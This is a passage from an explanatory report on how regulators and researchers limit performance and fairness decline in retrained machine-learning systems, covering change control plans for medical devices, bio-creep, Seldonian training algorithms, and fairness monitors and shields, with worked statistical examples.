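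By August 2025 the FDA had authorised around 107 devices with plans, according to Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance*. This count doesn't measure how strict the plans are. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. MIM's summary is fairly specific, with numerical limits for distance and for the Dice scores of new structures. But it omits the margin for comparisons between releases, so an outsider can't calculate how much worse the results for a structure are allowed to become.

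### How permitted losses add up

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the manufacturer needs enough evidence to reject it. If *d* is the new model's performance minus the reference model's, and δ is the margin, the new model passes when

*d* − 1.645 × *SE* > −δ.

*SE* is the standard error of *d*, which shrinks as the number of test patients grows. The factor 1.645 gives a model that is worse by exactly δ a 5% chance of passing. (Some training methods use similar confidence bounds to decide whether to return a model at all.)

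Suppose a device detects 90% of cases of a disease, and each update may lower that rate by up to two percentage points. If the manufacturer compares each new version only with the previous one, ten updates could each stay within the margin and together lower detection to 70%. If it compares every version with the original, the total permitted loss stays at two percentage points, however many updates it makes.

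The loss of 0.20 is an upper limit that is practically impossible to reach, because a model that is really 0.02 worse passes only 5% of the time and this would have to happen ten times in a row. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. If the manufacturer tests both versions on 1,550 patients who have the disease, and the versions disagree on 10% of them, a new version that is really 0.01 worse passes about a third of the time.

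With ten times as many patients, an update that lowers detection by one point passes the test about 99% of the time, because the larger sample is enough to show that the loss is within the margin. Ten such updates in a row would have about a 90% chance of all passing, and together they would lower detection by ten points. More data makes each test more accurate but doesn't prevent this decline.

A manufacturer might accept such losses for good reasons. MIM's plan, for example, allows retraining to make the software faster. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable once in exchange for faster software, but not if the manufacturer makes the same trade every year.

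### How bad updates pass by luck

Updates that are worse than the margin allows can also get through by chance. Suppose a manufacturer proposes twelve such updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46%.

If only six of the twelve are unacceptable, the figure is about 26%. The results are not independent if the manufacturer reuses the same test patients, because a sample that happens to favour one bad model will probably favour similar ones too.

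A bad update does more harm if it becomes the reference for the next one, because the next model then has to match a lower standard. A worse model may then pass even without a lucky test result. Statisticians call the resulting decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this risk by simulation in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In their simulations, a manufacturer proposes a series of modified models, and a fixed policy decides which to approve as data accumulate. They compared simple policies, which do not necessarily limit the rate of bad approvals, with two policies that do. aACP-BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals, and aACP-BABR limits the proportion of approvals that are bad and the proportion of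 bad models that become benchmarks.

Both policies combine three statistical techniques. Alpha-investing gives the manufacturer a budget for false approvals. Each test uses part of the budget, and a successful test can add to it. Group-sequential testing allows repeated analyses as data accumulate by requiring stronger evidence than a single analysis would. Gate-keeping puts the comparisons in a fixed order and moves to the next one only if the model passes.

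Bio-creep occurred regularly under the policies without guarantees. The two policies with guarantees controlled it and still approved most of the useful changes that the others would have allowed. These results come from simulations, which show that repeated approvals can cause bio-creep but don't measure how often it occurs in real devices. The simulations also assume that the patient population stays the same.

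*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses that last assumption. If the patients change over time, the earlier error guarantees no longer hold, and even a comparison with the original model can mislead. Suppose the original detected 90% of cases at launch but detects only 80% after hospitals buy new scanners. A retrained model that detects 79% would be within the margin, although patients are much worse off than at launch.

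### What the remedies cost in data

The main remedies are a fixed reference model, a stricter test and a smaller margin. Their costs depend on how often the two models disagree. If both models run on the same patients and are equally good, the number of patients needed is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *c* / δ².

Here *c* is the predictive churn among these patients. The value *z*₁ is 1.645 if the permitted chance of a false pass is 5%, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if an equally good model should pass 80% of the time. The table counts only patients who have the disease, since the measure is the detection rate.

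| Approach | Churn | Margin | Patients with the disease per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous version | 10% | 0.02 | 1,550 |
| Same, with the 5% risk divided among twelve updates | 10% | 0.02 | 3,030 |
| Compare with the original version | 20% | 0.02 | 3,090 |
| Compare with the previous version, dividing the margin among ten updates | 10% | 0.002 | 155,000 |

Dividing the 5% risk among twelve updates keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, but it requires nearly twice as many patients and doesn't limit small losses within the margin. Dividing the margin does limit them, but a margin one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many patients. If 5% of the people tested have the disease, the manufacturer would have to test about three million people per update.

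Keeping the original model as the reference requires far fewer patients, even under the table's assumption that churn, and with it the number of patients, doubles as the models diverge. However, the manufacturer must keep the original model working and run it on new patients.

A fixed reference can also let an update undo earlier improvements. If several updates have raised detection from 90% to 96%, the next model could fall to 89%, seven points below the current version, and still be within the margin of the original. It makes sense to compare a retrained model with both the original and the current version, and to add an absolute minimum in case the patient population changes. A good model is more likely to fail if it has to pass three tests, so the manufacturer will need more data or have to accept more false rejections.

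American law already uses a fixed reference in one situation. When the predicate for a new device is another manufacturer's device with a change control plan, the new device must match the version that the FDA reviewed, not a version changed under the plan. A modified version can also serve as a predicate once it has received its own clearance, so the reference can change, but only after an FDA review.

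### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar rule. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after they reach the market, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, unless they alter the system's intended purpose.

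For medical devices, then, the question is what the manufacturer planned, whereas the European Commission's criterion for fine-tuned general-purpose models is computing power.

The documentation must describe the planned changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Unlike the FDA, the Act does not require a separate protocol with acceptance criteria. It also does not specify whether a provider should compare a retrained model with the original or with the latest release. A provider's plan could therefore be well documented and still allow performance to decline steadily. The Act's general requirements for accuracy and risk management would still apply, but they set no numerical limit on the decline.

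The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers mainly have to follow the EU's medical device rules, which set their own requirements for significant changes. Those rules will still apply alongside the AI Act, so a planned update that needs no new assessment under Article 43(4) may still need approval as a change to the device.

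### What regulators in other countries have agreed

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published common principles on 6 August 2026 in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They cover all medical software, not just AI, and build on earlier work, including principles that American, Canadian and British regulators agreed in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

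The IMDRF plan has the same three parts as the FDA's. Its acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The plan should also include a mechanism to prevent the manufacturer from implementing a change that fails these criteria.

The IMDRF document contains useful but vague guidance on bio-creep. Under this guidance, the impact assessment should compare the software after each change with the version that has none of the changes and, where possible, describe their combined effect. Manufacturers should also monitor cumulative changes over time. This suggests comparison with a fixed reference, but the document sets no limit on the total loss of performance and includes no method for controlling repeated errors. MIM's tests against the latest release could meet the general principles if its impact assessment covered the cumulative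 effect separately.

The IMDRF also discusses local changes, in which a manufacturer adapts the software to one hospital or even one patient. Such changes could help patients whom the general model serves badly, but they would make testing much harder. If 40 hospitals each had their own version, and each version needed 1,550 patients with the disease, testing one round of updates would require 62,000 such patients. Combining the hospitals' results would reduce that number but could hide a version that performs badly. Some countries may not allow local changes.

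The IMDRF's guidance on predetermined change control plans does not bind any regulator, and not every country accepts such plans. Australia's regulator wants to stay close to the IMDRF's approach, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Its draft guidance excludes changes to the intended use and vaguely described improvements from these plans. A manufacturer that sells in several countries may therefore be able to release an update in one while it waits for approval in another, and would then have to monitor two versions.

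### Devices that generate text

A device's outline of the brainstem can be compared with an expert's, and a diagnosis can often be checked against a later test result. A device that writes free text, such as a summary of a patient's records, is harder to test because there may be many acceptable answers. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for comments on assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The FDA warned that these devices may pose risks that traditional software and other AI devices do not.

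The paper received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, the professional society RAPS reports in *GenAI*. At a conference in Boston in October, American and British regulators discussed rules better suited to such products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

A change control plan for a generative device would need a measure of quality that stays meaningful after retraining. The experiments on fine-tuned language models suggest this will be difficult, because the choice of requests and automated judge could determine whether a model appeared safer or less safe. A plan could fix both in advance so that the manufacturer couldn't choose a more favourable test later. But the manufacturer would still have to check the judge against human experts after each retraining, as with a guard model.

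Many such devices would presumably also rely on a language model from another company. If that company updated its model, the device could change without the manufacturer deciding to change it. The manufacturer could avoid this by insisting on a fixed version, but only while the supplier kept it available. After that, the manufacturer would have to test the replacement under its plan or, if the plan did not cover a change of model, make a new submission.

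## Training methods that return a model only if it passes a statistical test

Under a change control plan, the manufacturer trains a model and then tests whether it meets the criteria. A Seldonian algorithm includes the test in the training program. The user specifies what counts as unacceptable behaviour and how much risk of it to accept. The program returns either a model that has passed a test on held-back data or the message "no solution found".

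*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed the approach and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Other researchers have since built tools that enforce similar limits on a running model.

### What the guarantee covers

The user supplies a function *g* that is positive if a model's behaviour is unacceptable and zero or negative if it is acceptable. For a 5% limit on violations, *g* would be the model's true violation rate minus 0.05. The user also chooses δ, the accepted risk of getting an unacceptable model. If *D* is the training data and *a*(*D*) is what the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

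Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

This form suits population properties. It can also express statistical consistency, by setting *g* = |μ(new) − μ(old)| − ε.

The probability describes how results vary across datasets, because any particular model either meets the limit or does not. If δ is 0.05 and a company repeated the whole process with many fresh datasets, at most about 5% of the runs would return a model that violates the limit.

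The formula counts "No solution found" as an acceptable result, so it limits the share of all training runs that return an unacceptable model, but not the share of returned models that are unacceptable. Suppose 80 of 100 training runs produce an unacceptable candidate, and 5% of those pass the test. The other 20 produce acceptable candidates, and half of those pass. The company gets 14 models, of which 4 (29%) are unacceptable. The guarantee still holds because only 4 of the 100 runs returned an unacceptable model.

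### From data to a model or no model

The algorithm starts by splitting the data. The original version for linear regression puts 20% in one part and 80% in the other.

The method uses the smaller part of the data to search for a single candidate, the most accurate model that is also predicted to pass the later test. A model chosen because it performs well on one dataset usually performs worse on the next, so the search deliberately uses a cautious prediction. One version doubles the margin of error when predicting the test result.

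The algorithm then runs the candidate on the larger part and calculates an upper confidence bound on *g*. It returns the candidate if the bound is zero or below, and "no solution found" otherwise. A poor search for candidates makes "no solution found" more likely but does not affect the guarantee. Reusing the search data in the test would weaken the guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality provides a bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the data, only that each value lies within a known range. For a violation rate measured on *m* independent test cases, the upper bound is

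observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*m*).

With 2,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 2.7 percentage points. Under a 5% limit, a model with an observed violation rate of 2% passes because its upper bound is 4.7%, while one with a rate of 3% fails because its bound is 5.7%. To pass, a model can have at most 45 violations in the 2,000 cases, or 2.25%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a large margin because it has to hold for the worst possible data. Student's t-test gives a much smaller one and would allow up to 85 violations, but it assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee depends on such an approximation. In a test on artificial data about job applicants, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.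 For simple yes-or-no violations, a company can avoid this choice by using an exact test for proportions, which would allow about 83 violations without any approximation.

### Predicting students' grades

The first experiment with real data used records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. The task was to use nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. Thomas and colleagues defined unfairness as a difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, and set the limit at 0.05 grade points with δ = 0.05.

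Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted men's grades too high and women's too low, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the gap at 0.03 or less, but their overall errors were slightly larger.

A simpler remedy is to add a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. The gap was still 0.26 with a small penalty, but fell to 0.04 with one ten times as large. So a penalty can work, but the user doesn't know in advance how large it has to be.

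The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a model in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out one student and trained on all the others. The runs therefore used almost identical data and could not show how often the method fails on fresh data.

Thomas and colleagues tested this better in a further experiment, which predicted whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0 and ran 250 trials at each of many sample sizes. They used five definitions of fairness. One required the ratio between the sexes' rates of favourable predictions to be at least 0.80. The Seldonian methods always returned unfair models less often than the 5% limit allowed. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair models when data were scarce, even under definitions they were designed for. With small samples, however, the Seldonian methods often returned no model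 or a less accurate one.

### Insulin doses in a simulator

The other original experiment concerned people with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. A dose calculator uses two personal settings, one for the current blood sugar level and one for the carbohydrates in the meal. A doctor proposes a range for each setting, and the algorithm tries to narrow the ranges using the patient's records.

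Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The algorithm could choose among 27 narrower pairs of ranges. The constraint was that a change must not increase low blood sugar, weighted by severity, compared with the doctor's original ranges. Because there were so few candidates, the algorithm tested all 27 without splitting the data and divided the 5% risk among the tests.

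The comparison method was the same algorithm without the constraint. Its objective already penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high, yet with little data it often chose settings that made low blood sugar worse. The risk of this fell below 5% only after about 75 days of records. In 200 trials with each amount of data, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar worse. It sometimes found an improvement after a month, frequently did from about 75 days, and always did after roughly five months, so the guarantee added little delay.

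Both methods increased the time the simulated patient spent with *high* blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 trials. This was correct, because each of the 27 options either increased high blood sugar or made overall control worse.

The choice of *g* therefore matters at least as much as the statistics. Thomas and colleagues say their framework cannot prevent harm the user never considered. It does make *g* easier to specify. In the insulin example, a doctor only has to recognise a bad day in the records and doesn't need to know which settings cause one. For the student data, UMass Amherst's web page about the research, *AI Safety*, describes an interface in which the user types a formula, such as a limit of 0.1 on the difference between men's and women's false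 negative rates.

### When the population changes

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test data. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption for demographic shifts, in which the proportions of groups such as men and women change but nothing changes within each group.

Suppose a credit model refuses 8% of creditworthy applicants under 30 and 2% of older ones, and the overall limit is 5%. If a fifth of creditworthy applicants in the test data are under 30, the overall rate is 3.2%. If their share rises to three-fifths after release, the rate becomes 5.6%, although the model has not changed.

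Shifty, a method by Giguere and colleagues, weights each test case by its group's future share divided by its current share. Here younger applicants get a weight of 3 and older ones 0.5, so the weighted test data give the correct future rate of 5.6%. If the user knows only a range for the future shares, the algorithm tests the model on the worst mix in that range.

The weights make the test less precise. A single violation can now count as 3 instead of 1, which triples Hoeffding's margin for 2,000 cases to 8.2 points. No model could then pass a test with a 5% limit. Giguere and colleagues used the t-test, whose margin in this example would be about 1.4 points.

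The researchers tested Shifty on the Brazilian student data and on 1994 American census records, using the latter to predict who earned more than $50,000. The census test applied a fairness constraint on race while the proportions of men and women changed. Existing methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after the shift, but Shifty did not, and with enough data it was as accurate as methods without a guarantee. However, the researchers created the shifts by resampling, so the data met the method's assumption by design. That assumption would fail if, for example, a recession made younger borrowers more likely to default.

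Real populations may change in ways that reweighting by group cannot correct. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example from American state data, where a model trained to predict income in 2014 can be less accurate and less fair on data from 2018.

A change in the population can invalidate guarantees about some measures but not others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group while sick and healthy people otherwise look the same to the model as before. Error rates among the sick and among the healthy then stay the same, so a guarantee about them still holds, but a guarantee about the share of people the model flags may not. If a model flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, it flags 18% of a group when a tenth are sick and 26% when a fifth are. If the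 other group stays at 18%, the ratio between the two groups' flagging rates falls from 1.00 to 0.69.

Retraining on suitable data may also work better than testing models trained on the old data. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with a method that adjusts the training data before fitting a new model. Both improved fairness, but the adjusted data gave fairer models with similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty was given the exact future distribution. The data-adjustment method's developers ran the comparison, which measured average results, not guarantees.

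### Language models with a built-in safety test

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to fine-tuning language models. They use people's choices between pairs of replies to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. Fine-tuning then maximises helpfulness while keeping a pessimistic estimate of average harm below a threshold. Finally, they run the new model on held-back prompts and return it only if it passes a t-test. If it fails, the developer can keep the earlier model.

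In tests on three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method reportedly produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

"Safe" here means that the average harm score is low enough, but a low average can hide a few very harmful replies among many harmless ones. The threshold is also hard to interpret because the harm model learns only which of two replies is worse, so adding ten points to every score would fit the training data equally well. Someone has to decide which score corresponds to an unacceptable reply and, as with a guard model, recheck the harm model after each retraining.

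A company could avoid the first problem by defining *g* as the share of replies that break a written policy. The Hoeffding calculation would then apply directly, but the judge's mistakes would remain.

### Monitors that raise an alarm

A test before release cannot detect changes that happen afterwards. A fairness monitor counts a running model's decisions and estimates a measure of group fairness as they accumulate. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues have developed several, including one in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023). According to *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), such monitors can check statistical properties that classical monitors cannot, but they only issue warnings and do not change decisions.

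A monitor needs time to gather evidence. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 54% of another, the margin of error on the six-point gap is about ten points after 200 decisions per group and two points after 5,000. A monitor that recalculates after every decision also needs wider margins than a single test to limit false alarms.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool for decisions about credit, jobs and criminal justice. Users write the measure they want in RTLola, a specification language the researchers extended to express conditional probabilities, such as the chance of approval given membership of a group. They argue that earlier monitoring tools had serious shortcomings for this purpose, and that monitoring can support the human oversight the EU AI Act requires.

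### Shields that change decisions

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents shields that overrule a model when necessary to keep the gap between two groups within a limit at the end of a fixed period, such as 100 decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision.

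Suppose the limit on the gap in approval rates is ten percentage points. With one decision left, the lender has approved 30 of 50 applicants in group A and 24 of 49 in group B. The last applicant belongs to group B, and the model recommends refusal. Refusal would leave group B at 48% and the gap at 12 points. The shield therefore approves the loan, which brings group B to 50% and the gap to ten points.

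A good shield also intervenes earlier when this is likely to be cheaper. Cano and colleagues calculate the best policy in advance by working backwards from the end of the period. The final cost is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. At each earlier point, the expected cost is

*v* = Σ θ(*x*) × min{*v*(keep), *c* + *v*(change)},

where θ(*x*) is the probability that the next case is *x*, *c* is the cost of overruling the model, and *v*(keep) and *v*(change) are the expected costs afterwards. For approval rates, only four counts matter (applicants and approvals in each group), so the calculation took about a second for 100 decisions.

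The researchers tested shields on four public datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with models from five training methods, four of them designed for fairness. Without a shield, the models broke the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases and the limit on equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who deserve approval, in 65%. With a shield, they never broke either limit.

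With a ten-point limit on approval rates, accuracy fell by less than nine percentage points in every comparison. Under equal opportunity it fell by between about 2 and 60 points, with losses above 50 on the German credit data. One likely reason is that the shield gets the information on who deserved approval only after it has decided, so it may have to treat nearly everyone alike to be certain of meeting the limit. A lender could not use the equal-opportunity version as it stands, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

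Like a hard limit in a runtime filter, a shield still applies after retraining. If the retrained model has a wider gap, the shield overrides it more often. The final approval rates would look normal, so the lender should also record how often the shield intervenes, which would reveal the change.

A model can meet a fairness limit in every period and still break it overall. Suppose a lender approves 10% of applicants from each of two groups in one quarter and 80% from each in the next. If group A has 10 applicants in the first quarter and 90 in the second, while group B has 90 and then 10, the lender approves 73 of 100 applicants in group A and 17 of 100 in group B. Cano and colleagues propose a shield that recalculates its policy each period from the full record. It met the limits in all their tests, but its guarantee depends on enough applicants from both groups.

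*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) instead presents shields that choose partly at random and guarantee convergence in the long run. These shields may suit a service that runs indefinitely, but they give less assurance about a regulator's annual review than fixed-period shields do.

The main objection to shields is that they treat individuals differently depending on their group and when they apply. In the example, an identical applicant from group A would not have received this help. In American lending, a shield that used sex or race would probably also break the ban on using those traits in credit decisions. Cano and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the shield adjusts recommendations before a human expert decides. The expert could reject the adjustment, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

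### Measures that cannot all be equal

A user may also ask for several kinds of fairness that no realistic model can provide at once. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 800 in group A and 600 in group B who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved | 720 of 800 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Would default: approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
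| Share of approved loans repaid | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |

People who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups, and approved loans are equally likely to be repaid. But people who would default are much more likely to get a loan in group A than in group B, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.75. Raising the approval rate in group B would improve the ratio but make at least one of the first two probabilities differ between the groups.

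Even a perfect model would not remove the conflict. If it approved exactly the people who would repay, it would make no errors in either group, but the ratio would still be 0.75. As long as repayment rates differ between the groups, equal approval rates require some errors.

A Seldonian algorithm with tight limits on all these measures should return "no solution found", however much data it has. The algorithm provides no way to rank the measures by importance. The law determines which matters most in some cases, and otherwise the organisation has to choose and explain its choice.

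### Small groups

The data requirement is often a more immediate obstacle. The original regression algorithm compares groups by pairing each member of the smaller group with one member of the larger group and leaving out the rest. If the test data contain 10,000 men and 200 women, it uses only 200 pairs.

With a ten-point limit on the gap in approval rates, δ = 0.05 and 200 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 19 points, so the algorithm would reject every model, even one with no measured gap. A t-test would give a margin of just under ten points if approval rates were around 60%, so only a model with almost no measured gap could pass. A model with a measured gap of five points would need about 740 pairs to pass under the t-test and 2,950 under Hoeffding's inequality.

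In the method's defence, the lender would be short of data whichever method it used, and an ordinary training program would return a model without any warning of the shortage. But a strict test may keep a fairer new model from replacing an unfair old one because the affected group is small.

### When training returns no model

Thomas and colleagues treat "no solution found" as harmless because the organisation can usually keep its existing model. This holds for the insulin calculator, where the doctor's original settings remain available. If the old model has drifted out of compliance or a new law has made it unlawful, keeping it is no longer harmless, but "no solution found" would still count as acceptable under the formula.

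The company also cannot tell from the message what went wrong. There may be too little data, the limits may conflict, or the search may have missed a good model. Thomas and colleagues list better explanations as future work. For now, a company can get some idea by comparing the candidate's observed result with the limit. If the result was well within the limit, more data would probably help. If it was over the limit, the company needs a different model or has to reconsider its requirements.

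Running the program again with a new random split is risky because each attempt increases the chance of a false pass, as repeated approvals do for medical devices.

There seems to be no public example of a lender or device manufacturer using a Seldonian algorithm or a fairness shield in a regulated product. Thomas and colleagues present their algorithms as proof of principle and warn against using the insulin method directly on patients. A change control plan could in principle specify *g*, δ and the test data, so the regulator would know exactly what each retrained model must satisfy. It would also have to specify what happens when no model passes and the old one is no longer acceptable, such as handing decisions to staff or suspending the service.
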